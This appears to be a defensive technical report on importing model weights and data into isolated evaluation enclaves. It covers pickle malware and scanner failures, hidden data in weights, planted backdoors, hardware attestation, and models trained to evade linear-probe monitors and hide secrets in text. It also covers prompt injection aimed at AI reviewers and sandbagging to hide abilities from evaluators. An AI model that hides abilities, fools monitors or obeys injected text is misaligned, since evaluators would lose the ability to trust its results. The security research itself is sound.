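Software saves a model by converting the objects in memory into bytes that it can later convert back. Pickle, Python's built-in tool for this, saves a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects. Loading a pickle file starts a small interpreter that carries out the instructions one by one (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026, *DITTO*). Most instructions only rebuild data, for example by adding numbers to a list. Others can import a function already installed on the machine, run it on inputs from the file, or change objects outside the model.

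A legitimate file might use one instruction to import a function that builds a matrix and another to call it with the matrix's dimensions. A malicious file can use the same two instructions to import the function that runs operating-system commands and pass it a command, which runs during loading, before anyone queries the model.

In March 2026, somebody uploaded a file to Hugging Face disguised as a version of the language model Qwen2. The model should have had about 300 MB of weights, but the file was 10.2 KB and contained a command that gave the attacker remote control of the victim's computer. None of the site's scanners had flagged it when Ali and Case found it three days later, after 108 downloads (*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, 2026).

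Safer formats exist, but pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Developers of large language models now mostly publish weights in safetensors, which holds only data. Evaluators are more likely to find pickle in training checkpoints, older models and small helper models such as image classifiers.

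Other formats besides pickle have this problem. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, can save a model as a graph of operations, and some of its legitimate operations read files or contact other computers. Ali and Case tested four published attacks built from such operations, including one that leaked a file and one that opened a command line for the attacker.

### Risks that remain with data-only weights

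A package can contain code even if its weights don't. New model designs often need Python code that the standard libraries lack, so developers ship it in the same folder as the weights. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs this code only if the user turns on a setting called `trust_remote_code`. The code can then do anything the user's account can do. The evaluator's staff should read the code first and install the reviewed copy with the rest of the inference software, so that the library never runs code directly from the weights folder.

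The prompt template arranges the user's text in the layout the model learned in training. It is also a small program, usually written in Jinja, a language with loops and conditions. Software should run templates in a sandbox, but in 2024 researchers found that llama-cpp-python, a popular package for running GGUF models, did not. A template inside a model file could therefore run commands on the user's machine. Even a sandboxed template can add a hidden instruction to every prompt, such as one to do badly on chemistry questions. Staff can catch this by printing the exact text that reaches the model for a few sample prompts.

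A file in a data-only format can still be dangerous if the software that reads it has flaws. If a file declares a list of 10 items but supplies 1,000, badly written software may reserve memory for 10, copy in all 1,000 and overwrite whatever comes after it. An attacker who chooses the extra items carefully may be able to take over the program. Security researchers found several flaws of this general kind in GGUF software in 2024.

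### How often scanners are wrong

Most model scanners read a pickle file without running it and compare the functions it imports with a list of dangerous or permitted ones. But harmless and malicious files can import the same functions. For example, `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name, is used both in attacks and in YOLO models, a popular family of image-recognition models. Qin and colleagues checked 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", most of them YOLO models, and found all 21 harmless, although three widely used scanners flagged every one.

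Two studies from late 2026 measured how often scanners miss malicious files and how often they raise false alarms. Ali and Case, who also built a scanner called ModelShield, used 84 malicious and 252 harmless files. Qin and colleagues, who built one called DITTO, used 92 malicious and 959 harmless ones, and about a third of their files came from the same collection.

| Scanner | Missed (Ali and Case) | False alarms (Ali and Case) | Missed (Qin and colleagues) | False alarms (Qin and colleagues) |
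|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 10.7% | 6.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 6.0% | 6.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 97.6% | 100% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | 2.4% | 36.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| ModelShield | 44.0% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DITTO | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 0.7% |

Fickling missed nearly every malicious file in one of the two studies and almost none in the other. Ali and Case report that it couldn't read PyTorch's archives and crashed on some instructions. Qin and colleagues got a result from it for 98.9% of their files, and they excluded files that a scanner couldn't process from that scanner's error rates. This exclusion also improves the reported results for ModelScan, which failed to process about a fifth of the files. Evaluators shouldn't rely on either set of figures without testing the scanner on known safe and malicious files in their own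 staging area.

Unlike the older scanners, ModelShield runs the model and monitors its system calls for sequences such as reading a password file and then sending out a similar amount of data. Its 44% miss rate is less serious than it looks, because 23 of the 37 files it missed ran without doing anything harmful. Many of these only printed a message. A more serious weakness is that malicious code can stay inactive during the scan and run only on a particular date or in response to a particular question. Ali and Case also limited their scans to files of up to 5 GB, and a typical shard of a frontier model is more than three times that size.

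DITTO follows the pickle instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then uses a language model to judge whether the sequence looks malicious. The result depends heavily on the language model. The default, a DeepSeek model, missed none of the 92 malicious files, but GPT-4.1-nano missed 24. Qin and colleagues accessed the DeepSeek model over the internet, so an evaluator would need to run a copy in the staging area. An attacker might also put text in the file to make the language model classify the file as safe. This failed in a preliminary test, though Qin and colleagues accept that a more sophisticated attempt might work.

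Ali and Case also ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites in spring 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. ModelScan detected 29% of these, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. The comparison favours ModelShield because it includes only files that ModelShield had caught. For a fairer test, Ali and Case ran the other scanners on 10,000 of the models and checked all 565 alerts by hand. Only eight files were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of them.

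That is about 70 alerts for every malicious file, far too many for a public site with millions of models, but an evaluator importing one model can investigate every alert. Missed files are the bigger worry, since an attacker can download the same scanners and keep changing a file until it passes. None of the older scanners caught all 29 evasion techniques that Ali and Case took from published research, and Qin and colleagues discovered another weakness while building DITTO.

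Sometimes a file appears clean because no scanner could read it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes two malicious test files in the Skops format, which none of Hugging Face's scanners supported. The site labelled both "Safe". Staging software should treat an unreadable file as having failed inspection.

### What a safetensors file contains

Instead of searching a complicated file for signs of an attack, staff can insist on a format so simple that they can account for every byte. Safetensors has three parts:

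| Part | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Header length | 8 bytes | A whole number, *N* |
| Header | *N* bytes | A text list giving each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions |
| Raw numbers | The rest of the file | The values of all the tensors, one after another |

A tensor is a grid of numbers, and a model's weights consist of many of them. The positions in the header count from the first byte of the raw numbers. Suppose the first tensor is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at 16 bits (2 bytes) each:

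4,096 × 4,096 × 2 = 33,554,432 bytes

The header should say that this tensor starts at 0 and ends at 33,554,432, where the next one starts. A validator, a small program that checks the file against the format's rules, can test three equations:

end − start = product of the dimensions × bytes per number

start of each tensor = end of the one before

file size = 8 + *N* + end of the last tensor

If all three conditions hold, no tensors overlap and the file has no unexplained bytes. A program added to the end would make the file too long, and one inserted between two tensors would leave a gap. The format contains no instructions for the loading software to run, so it only has to copy numbers into memory.

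The validator should also reject duplicate names, unknown number types and excessively long headers. It can compare the names and shapes with the model's configuration, and use the index to confirm that every tensor appears in exactly one shard. The header has an optional metadata entry that can hold any text. Hugging Face's software usually writes one short label there, so the evaluator can reject anything else.

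These checks are fast because the validator doesn't have to read the weights. A header describing 1,000 tensors is about 100 kilobytes, so checking the structure of a 2 TB model should take seconds. But skipping the weights means the validator can't detect whether they have been altered or contain hidden data.

### Transform, then verify

Britain's NCSC based its pattern for safely importing data on the same preference for simple formats. According to *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a brochure from Glasswall, which sells file-cleaning software, the importer converts a complex file into a simple format, verifies the simple file's structure and meaning, and prevents any active code from running at the destination. New Zealand's security manual also recommends conversion, which GCSB (2025) expects to destroy most malicious active content.

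The transformer and the verifier should run on separate machines. The transformer has to open the hostile file, so an attacker may take it over and control its output. The verifier receives only the simple format and needs very little code, so the attacker has much less to exploit.

Digital Watch reports that the NCSC will eventually replace this pattern with new ones. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026), a law firm's summary of the May guidance, describes six design principles for new systems. The idea behind the old pattern is still in use. The NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, written for industrial control systems, recommends a "known good" approach that admits only data with the expected structure and values.

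In that guidance, NCSC also expects cross-domain systems to use hardware to verify at least the structure of untrusted content. A diode followed by software that makes the content safe doesn't qualify, because the software may have flaws. The staging area between two diodes would also fall short if all its checks ran in software. Safetensors suits hardware checking fairly well, since most of its rules need only addition and comparison. The text header is harder to check because its entries vary in length, but the transformer could rewrite them as fixed-length records for the crossing.

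### Converting a pickle file

Conversion from pickle to safetensors follows the transform-and-verify pattern. Staff load the pickle file on a disposable machine that has no network connection and holds no secrets. They should first try PyTorch's weights-only loader, which permits only a short list of functions. Restricted loaders also block some harmless models. PickleBall, a similar research tool, blocked 51 of 252. If the restricted loader blocks a file, staff can reject the file or load it with the ordinary loader and wipe the machine afterwards.

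The converter then writes the tensors to a safetensors file, without the pickle instructions. A second machine, which has never loaded the pickle file, runs the validator on the new file.

A malicious pickle file could still have taken over the converter and changed some of the weights, and the new file would pass every structural check. PyTorch's current format is a zip archive that keeps the raw numbers in separate files from the pickle instructions for assembling them. A small program can usually detect changed weights by comparing those numbers with the ones in the new file, without running the instructions.

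The converted file has a new hash, so the evaluator needs to sign both it and a record linking it to the original. The record should include both hashes, the version of the conversion software, the date and the names of the staff involved. Without it, nobody could later show that the tested file came from the one the developer signed. It is simpler for the developer of a closed model to convert the weights before signing, and the evaluator can make this a condition of the transfer.

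### From the staging area to the enclave

The staging area that Thiergart and colleagues require for outside data must be physically separate from internal systems, and the equipment that moves files onwards must enforce the screening, so that a hurried employee can't skip it. For model weights, the process could work like this:

| Step | What happens | Reasons to quarantine the file |
|---|---|---|
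| Receive | Staff copy the files to the staging machine and check the hashes and signature | The file doesn't match the manifest |
| Identify | Software reads the file's contents to find its real format | The format is unknown or doesn't match the file's name |
| Scan | Several scanners examine the file | A scanner raises an alert, crashes or can't read the format |
| Convert | A disposable machine rewrites the file in a simple format | The conversion fails |
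| Verify | A separate machine checks the new file | The file breaks any rule |
| Release | Staff sign the new copy and send it into the enclave | |

File names aren't enough to identify a file's format. Ali and Case note that a file whose name ends in ".bin" may be in any of three formats. Files that arrive as safetensors can skip conversion but still need verification.

Datasets go through the same steps, with plain text as the simple format. NCSC advises decoding any encoded content inside a field and checking the result, because a harmless-looking string of letters may hide something else. Thiergart and colleagues also want evaluation data screened for jailbreaks and other text designed to manipulate a model. Safety tests often contain such text on purpose, so a good detector would quarantine much of the dataset. To avoid this, the evaluator can have the test's author approve the questions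 in advance and list their hashes.

GCSB requires New Zealand agencies to block all executables and active content from entering a domain classified CONFIDENTIAL or above. Applied literally to an evaluation, this rule would keep out the inference server. The evaluator therefore needs a separate approval process for software, in which staff review the code, build it themselves where they can, and sign the result.

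Files that fail a check stay in quarantine until a person decides what to do with them. ismcontrol's *ISM-1778*, a copy of an Australian government rule on manual imports, applies this to all data that fails. Thiergart and colleagues send reviewers the files that the software flags and those that cause errors or give ambiguous results. They let reviewers examine only a sample if there are too many, but a model package may contain only about a hundred files, so its reviewers can examine every failure.

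Reviewers can examine a pickle file without loading it by using Python's `pickletools`, which lists the file's instructions without running them. Qin and colleagues used it to inspect 706 files by hand. The work is slow, because loading each of their test files took 2,995 steps on average. DITTO cut these to the 404 that mattered for security, which is still a lot to read. If the reviewer can't explain an alert, the evaluator should ask the developer for a clean copy in safetensors.

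Reviewers may feel pressure to approve a doubtful file near the end of a 30-day testing period. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) holds users accountable for every data transfer they perform, and an evaluator can do the same for reviewers by logging who released each quarantined file and why.

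## What inspection cannot find in terabytes of weights and data

The checks in the staging area can catch programs, malformed files and altered bits, but they can't show that two terabytes of well-formed numbers are harmless. Many scanners can't handle files that large. Faster scanners wouldn't be enough, because nobody knows what harmful weights look like.

### Scanners made for smaller files

An evaluator might choose ClamAV, a free antivirus program, to scan files offline. According to *clamd.conf*, the manual page for its settings, ClamAV skips files over 100 MB by default and, by design, cannot scan files over 2 GB. Aitchison (2025), answering a question on the ClamAV users' mailing list, put the limit at 4 GB. A typical shard is 17 GB, far above either figure. Staff should turn on ClamAV's alert for oversized files, which is off by default, because they could otherwise easily mistake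 an unscanned shard for a clean one.

VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many antivirus engines, accepts files of up to 650 MB. Its page *Get a URL for uploading large files* says that some engines time out on big files or don't scan them at all. Secret weights shouldn't be uploaded there, because its page *Upload a file* says that every submission joins a dataset that other users can access.

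Cloud companies' scanners can handle larger files. Microsoft scans files of up to 50 GB in its cloud storage. Amazon Web Services (AWS) allows up to 100 GB, according to its *Quotas in Malware Protection for S3*. Its limit was 5 GB before September 2025.

| Scanner | Largest file | A 17 GB shard | A 2 TB model in one file |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClamAV, default setting | 100 MB | 170 times too large | 20,000 times too large |
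| VirusTotal | 650 MB | 26 times too large | About 3,100 times too large |
| ClamAV, maximum in the manual | 2 GB | 8.5 times too large | 1,000 times too large |
| Microsoft | 50 GB | Fits | 40 times too large |
| AWS | 100 GB | Fits | 20 times too large |

Both cloud scanners could therefore accept a sharded model, but only if the evaluator uploaded readable weights to a cloud account. Microsoft can't scan files that customers encrypted before uploading, and its scans time out after 30 minutes to three hours, depending on the file.

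The developer could instead split the model into 2,000 shards of 1 GB, which ClamAV could scan once staff had raised its limits. But Microsoft warns that detection may fail when a file arrives in fragments, because the end of a malicious file can look harmless on its own. Malware split across two shards might go undetected in the same way.

Organisations sometimes transfer files that are too large for their virus scanner without scanning them. Altinn, the Norwegian government's digital services platform, normally limits transfers to 50 GB because of its virus scanner. Altinn's *Large Files* tells users with bigger files to ask for approval and then switch the scan off.

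Cross-domain filters have a similar problem because they were designed for other kinds of data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019), part of the Australian Signals Directorate, lists typical uses such as fixed-format military messages, business files and bulk operational data. The examples of safe conversion in GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025) are all office documents, such as a Word file turned into a PDF or a slide presentation turned into images. OPSWAT, which sells such filters, concedes on its *Cross Domain Solutions* page that filtering works best on users' files that can be converted, and that disk images and software containers are difficult or impossible to inspect with traditional tools.

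For these files, OPSWAT locks two identical copies so that neither can run. Staff inspect one copy in an isolated area while the other waits, and only a verdict of "clean" or "dirty" crosses the boundary. If the verdict is "clean", the system unlocks the waiting copy. This protects the enclave from anything that goes wrong during the inspection, but it doesn't improve detection.

GCSB recommends blocking files that a filter can't inspect, with an accountable process for approving exceptions. An evaluator that follows this advice will need an exception for almost every model it imports.

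### Numbers with no readable meaning

Even a scanner with no size limit needs rules for telling good data from bad. Filters can check a document against a specification, for example by rejecting a date that doesn't exist or an age of 900. GCSB also lists keyword searches and manual inspection, which work because people can read documents. These checks reveal little about model weights, because almost any number is a valid weight and nobody can tell what a weight does by reading it.

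Many language models store each weight in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. One bit gives the sign, eight bits (the exponent) give the number's rough size, and seven give its finer digits. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025), a paper on compressing models, found that weights use only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents. *LCT* (2026) found that 9 to 11 exponents accounted for at least 99% of the weights in the largest groups of weights in Nemotron-H-8B, an NVIDIA model. A filter could therefore flag a weight with an unusual exponent.

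The other eight bits are distributed almost evenly, like coin flips, and encrypted data looks the same. These bits take up 1 TB of a 2 TB model, and a filter has no rule for judging them one by one.

An attacker who wanted to hide data would need only a small part of that space. With one spare bit in each of a trillion parameters:

1,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 125 GB

*EvilModel* (2021) demonstrated this kind of hiding on a much smaller scale, putting 36.9 MB of malware into a 178 MB image-recognition model. The model lost less than 1% of its accuracy and passed VirusTotal's scanners. More than 3,000 payloads of that size would fit in 125 GB.

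Malware hidden in weights can't do anything until a program extracts and runs it. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (Wood and Stringer, 2026) assumes that a small routine does this when the model loads, using code in a pickle file or packaged with the weights. An evaluator blocks both routes by accepting only reviewed code and weights stored in data-only formats. The routine could still arrive weeks later in a software patch, where it might look innocent because the malicious part is already in the weights. Reviewers should therefore question any patch that reads the weights for a purpose other than running or studying the model.

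### Removing hidden data without finding it

Because hidden data is so hard to detect, some researchers try to destroy any that might be there. In *GrayShield*, Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues (2026) overwrite the least important bits of each weight with a fixed sequence independent of the old values. They prove that this destroys any data hidden only in those bits, whatever error-correcting code the attacker used.

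Several methods were tested on four small language and image models, using two real pieces of malware. Before cleaning, an attacker could recover essentially every hidden bit. After a perfect cleaning, 50% of the recovered bits would still be correct, because random guessing gets half of them right.

| Method | Hidden bits recovered correctly | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 bits | 50.1% | 0.07% |
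| Overwriting the least important bits (GrayShield) | 50.3% | 0.10% |
| Fine-tuning | 54.7% | 0.38% |
| Adding random noise | 68.5% | 0.02% |
| Flipping random bits | 97.3% | 0.01% |

Noise is less effective than its result of 68.5% might suggest. If errors fall at random and a proportion *p* of the bits are wrong, information theory gives the share of the original space that an attacker can still use:

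usable share = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.315, the share is about 10%, which leaves about 13 GB of the 125 GB in the earlier example. The noise results also varied widely from run to run, partly because Foundjem and colleagues tried several strengths of noise.

Overwriting looks much better, but the models had only 86 to 125 million parameters and stored their weights at 32 bits. The recommended setting overwrites 19 of the 23 bits that hold a weight's finer digits and leaves four. A bfloat16 weight has only seven such bits, so leaving four would overwrite three that the model uses. Foundjem and colleagues have not shown that models still work well after losing those three bits. Their proof also doesn't cover data hidden in other bits or elsewhere in the file.

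Wood and Stringer destroy hidden data by reordering a model's weights. Suppose one layer produces two numbers, and the next layer adds three times the first to five times the second. Swapping the two numbers doesn't change the total if the 3 and the 5 are swapped too. The same trick works throughout a language model, so its weights can be reordered without changing what it computes. An attacker's program would then look for its data in the wrong places.

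An earlier reordering method left more than a third of a language model's weights in place and never removed data hidden in the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers. Wood and Stringer moved every weight. In every trial on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, this destroyed data hidden by three published techniques. Unlike overwriting, reordering has not been proven to defeat unpublished techniques.

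### Behaviour planted in training

A model can also be dangerous because of what it learned. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Reordering the weights can't remove a backdoor, because the reordered model behaves exactly as before.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no method that finishes in a practical amount of time can find certain backdoors. They gave separate proofs for inspectors who can only query the model and for those who can read its weights.

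An attacker can build a model that changes its answer when the input contains a valid digital signature made with the attacker's private key. An inspector who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find such an input. The proof applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. Evaluators already rely on that assumption when they check the developer's signature on the package. But an inspector who can read the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

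The other proof is closer to an evaluator's situation in an enclave, because the inspector has both the weights and the training data. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and no efficient test can distinguish the finished model from an honestly trained one. This proof's conditions are much narrower, since it assumes that a mathematical problem related to modern cryptography is hard to solve, and it covers simple models that learn on top of a fixed set of random features, not large language models. Together the proofs rule out a detector that works on every model, but a detector could still catch the backdoors that people actually plant in language models.

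In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner for backdoored models, which tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. The scanner prompts a model to repeat fragments of its training data, then tries those fragments as triggers and looks for unusual patterns in the model's attention and output. It works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. The tests used versions of Phi-4, Llama 3, Gemma and other models with up to 14 billion parameters. Among models trained to produce a fixed hostile sentence after a trigger phrase, the scanner caught 36 of 41 (88%), with no false alarms on 13 clean models.

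An evaluator could use this scanner inside an enclave, because it only needs to run the model, but a clean result would be weak evidence that a frontier model has no backdoor. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, and a trillion-parameter model is about 70 times larger than the biggest one they tested. The method also works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase and the response is predictable. A real attacker could use a topic or a date as the trigger, with no fixed wording, and make the response vary. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13 clean models in the test.

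Attackers can also train a model to avoid a known detector. *Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) studied models fine-tuned to take a secret from the prompt and encode it in fluent, ordinary-looking text. Such a model could read secret test questions in an enclave and hide them in logs that reviewers would approve. Checking the text alone rarely reveals this, so earlier researchers proposed linear probes, which are simple classifiers that look for the secret in the model's activations.

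Westphal and colleagues then trained five models of 8 to 14 billion parameters to evade the probes. When evasion succeeded, the recipient could still recover the secret, but less of it showed up in the part of the activations that tracks the text's content. It depended instead on combinations of signals, which a simple probe can miss. A better probe can look for those combinations, but the attacker can then train against that probe too. An evaluator should therefore assume that anyone capable of planting a backdoor has tested it against every published detector.

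### Text written for the model that reads it

Datasets are easier to read than weights, but a sentence in a dataset can also be an attack. A programming question might contain a comment telling the model to copy its other test questions into the answer. Staff can't simply block instructions, because the model is meant to respond to them.

The same text might target an AI reviewer. A person who spent 30 seconds on each of a million test items would need more than 8,000 hours, about four years of full-time work, so evaluators will be tempted to have a language model screen them. An attacker can use an item to tell the reviewer that someone has already approved the file. Thiergart and colleagues include this threat in their draft standard, which mentions code designed to compromise AI systems that review or harden other code.

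The draft's screening rule covers evaluation data and anything else an AI model might take as input, including prompts, code, configuration files, images, audio and video. The screening tools must also resist attempts to bypass them. Yet Thiergart and colleagues describe reliable detection of such content as an open research problem, and they are unsure whether the necessary breakthroughs will come. They ask organisations to fund research on it, but that won't help evaluators who need to screen a dataset now.

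The evaluator can at least limit what a deceived reviewing model could do. The model should have no tools and no access to other files, and it should return only "pass" or "flag" for each item. If it sees one item at a time, a malicious item can't affect the verdict on the next. Staff can also mix in a few hundred attacks of their own and count how many the model flags, though the result will probably be too optimistic because it covers only attacks they thought of.

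Knowing where each item came from also helps. An evaluator that wrote its own questions on a protected machine faces much less risk than one that collected a million web pages for an agentic test. Web pages can carry instructions in places that human reviewers don't normally look, such as hidden text or small print in an image.

### What the remedies cost

Every method of cleaning weights changes the files, and most also change the model. If an evaluator rounds a 16-bit model to 8 bits and the developer then releases the 16-bit version, the evaluator has tested a model similar but not identical to the released one. Foundjem and colleagues measured an average accuracy change of only 0.07%, but they tested small models on simple classification, with 512 examples per test. A safety evaluator may care about a dangerous answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts, which a test with 512 examples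 would probably miss both before and after the cleaning.

Reordering does less damage. It leaves each weight's value unchanged but alters the order in which the computer adds numbers, which causes the same kind of rounding differences as a change of GPU. Wood and Stringer found that the most likely next token stayed the same after reordering at about 98.7% of positions for TinyLlama and Mistral 7B, and at 97.1% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. On TinyLlama, even the largest change from reordering was smaller than the change from 8-bit rounding. At a rate of 98.7%, about six choices would still differ in a 500-token text, so individual answers will often diverge even if overall scores barely change.

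As with a converted pickle file, the evaluator needs a signed record linking the cleaned files to the originals. The evaluator can still check the cleaned model against the developer's reference answers, but activations are harder to compare because reordering changes their order. Staff should record the new order so that they can reverse it.

The simplest way to keep the test valid is for the developer to clean the weights before signing them and release the cleaned version, so the evaluator tests what customers will use. If the developer refuses, reordering is better than rounding. Skipping cleaning may be reasonable for data-only weights from a known developer, because there would be no program to extract hidden malware. The case for cleaning is stronger for an open-weight model from an unknown uploader, especially if it came with its own code.

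Inspecting a random sample of the weights takes less work than inspecting them all but, like hashing a sample, will usually miss a single altered block. Even if staff picked the altered block, they would see only ordinary-looking numbers.

Relying on the developer's signature moves the problem to the developer, which is better placed to deal with it because it has the training data, the earlier checkpoints and a record of who changed what. But an honest developer may unknowingly sign a backdoored model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Developers train on text from across the internet, so an outsider might be able to get that many into the training data.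 Evaluators should therefore ask what the developer did to check that data.

### Treating the model as hostile

An evaluator can also assume that the inspection failed and build the enclave as if the weights contained malware and the model would try to escape. The machines would have no route to the outside, and only a small amount of data that people have reviewed could leave. Hidden malware that ran would have nowhere to send what it stole, and a backdoored model could attack only the imitation services built for the test. On this view, staff don't need to prove that two terabytes of weights are harmless, because the enclave would contain the harm.

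I find this largely convincing as an answer to theft and escape. It replaces a question that nobody can answer about a trillion numbers with questions that engineers can answer about cables, diodes and export rules. Thiergart and colleagues already apply some of this thinking. They require shielded racks for machines that process protected models, partly because an advanced model might be able to send signals through radio emissions. They also count misaligned models as a form of insider threat, although this version of the draft has no measures specific to them.

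Containment still depends on some inspection. Malware that ran in the enclave could delete the test data or attack the equipment that checks outgoing files, so staff need to keep executable code out of the weights. A model like those in the study by Westphal and colleagues could also hide a secret in an answer that reviewers had good reason to release.

False test results are a bigger problem, because the result is the one thing that has to leave the enclave. A model with a backdoor could recognise the test and hide a dangerous ability, a tactic known as sandbagging. The enclave would contain the model during testing, but if the developer then released it because of its reassuring score, the enclave would offer no protection against the harm it caused.

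The UK's AI Security Institute tested how well evaluators can detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of which sandbagged under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify the sandbagging models but couldn't do so reliably. Questioning the models failed because the sandbagging ones imitated weaker models well. Examining the models' internals was more promising.

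Fine-tuning worked best at recovering the hidden ability. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently brought the sandbagging models back to full performance. It sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement alone doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. For a safety test, the recovered score may matter more than whether the model was sandbagging, because that score is closer to what a thief or a determined user could get out of the model.

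An evaluator with the weights in an enclave can run this test itself, without showing the developer its questions. It should keep the original copy unchanged, fine-tune a second copy, and report both scores. Malware that falsifies the score file is easier to guard against, because staff can save the model's full answers and mark them again on a separate machine that has never held the weights.

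## Running secret weights inside a hardware enclave

Even with all these precautions, an evaluator on an isolated network still holds a readable copy of the weights, and some developers won't accept that however well the evaluator guards its building. With a hardware enclave, the developer can send encrypted weights to a machine it doesn't control and release the key only after checking which software the machine is running. The evaluator can send its questions the same way. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing needs to protect both sides' secrets, and that current methods protect the evaluator's particularly poorly.

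### How a processor shows what it is running

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Trask and colleagues point out that this check fails if the secrets leak from the chip or if the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to issue certificates.

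Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk with keys that exist only in the protected memory, so an operator who removed the disk would find only encrypted data.

The chip also measures, or hashes, the software before it runs. The lowest layer hashes the operating system, the operating system hashes the program that launches software images, and that program hashes the image containing the test. Each layer does this before handing over control to the next, so a change anywhere in the stack changes the measurements.

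The chip then signs a report containing all these measurements. This is the attestation. The report includes two more items, which stop a dishonest operator from reusing it:

- **A nonce**, a random number chosen by whoever asked for the report. Without it, the operator could save a report from an honest session and present it again later while running different software.
- **A temporary public key** that the enclave created when it started. The developer encrypts its reply with this key, so only that enclave can read it. Without it, the operator could pass on a genuine report from one machine and collect the secrets on another.

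The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and the nonce, then compare the measurements with the values they expect. A hash doesn't reveal what a program does, so they also need to know which source code produced it. Trask and colleagues want builds to be reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the published source gets the same file and hash. One honest person who gets a different hash can then expose a substitution.

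Nobody outside the manufacturer can do this for the lowest layers, because their source code is secret. But the report includes their version numbers, so a developer can refuse to send weights to a chip with outdated firmware. Every customer also gets the same firmware, so an operator can't prepare a special version for one victim.

### Releasing the key to the weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out how to prepare a model for such a machine. Pattern Labs is an AI security company, and the design is for companies that serve models to customers, but a developer could use the same procedure for a safety test:

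1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key held by a key service. The encrypted weights can then go into ordinary cloud storage.
2. The operator starts the enclave, which copies in the encrypted weights.
3. The enclave sends the key service its attestation and the encrypted data key.
4. The key service checks the attestation. If the measurements are on its approved list, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the enclave's temporary public key and sends it back.
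5. The enclave recovers the data key and decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.
6. The enclave passes the weights to the GPU over an encrypted channel, and the model starts.

The GPU needs its own protection because it is a separate device with separate memory. NVIDIA's H100 can encrypt its traffic to and from the CPU, produce its own attestation and switch off the debugging features that would let someone read its memory. Older GPUs can be attached to a protected CPU, but the weights then travel unencrypted between the two.

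A cipher becomes less safe when one key encrypts too much data, and model weights are large enough for this to matter. AES-GCM, a common choice, can encrypt at most about 69 GB as a single message, so a 2 TB model must be split into at least 30 pieces. Ordinary 17 GB shards are well under this limit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against using one key for too many copies of a model, because a thief who stole that key could decrypt them all.

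The location of the key service largely determines whom the developer has to trust:

| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own key service | Easy to set up, with built-in rules for enclaves | The cloud company, or a thief with the developer's administrator account, could change the rules and unlock the weights |
| A server owned by the developer | The cloud company can't change the rules | The key has to cross an outside network, and the developer must write the attestation checks correctly |
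| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build, especially if the enclave has no permanent storage |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND's recommendations for its top two security levels effectively require the key service to be inside the enclave. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the service offline and connecting it only when someone needs to unlock the weights. This arrangement suits safety tests well, because the evaluator may load the model only a few times.

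When the enclave shuts down, the chip destroys the memory key. Anything left in memory or on the enclave's disk becomes unreadable, so nobody has to find and erase it. But the encrypted weights remain in cloud storage, and a thief could copy them and wait for a way to break the encryption.

The developer also has to remove the old enclave's measurements from the key service's approved list. If they are still on the list when someone finds a flaw in the enclave's software after the test, an attacker can start the flawed version, pass attestation without forging anything, receive the key and use the flaw to extract the weights.

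### Checking the code inside

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. A program that can export the weights will pass attestation if both parties have approved it, so they need to read the code before they approve it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a small, general-purpose program that loads any model and contains no secrets, so both parties can inspect all of it. They also need to agree on who compiles it, because whoever compiles it could add something that isn't in the source code. At a security conference in 2016, researchers showed that one set of tools for building enclaves downloaded other tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have inserted malware.

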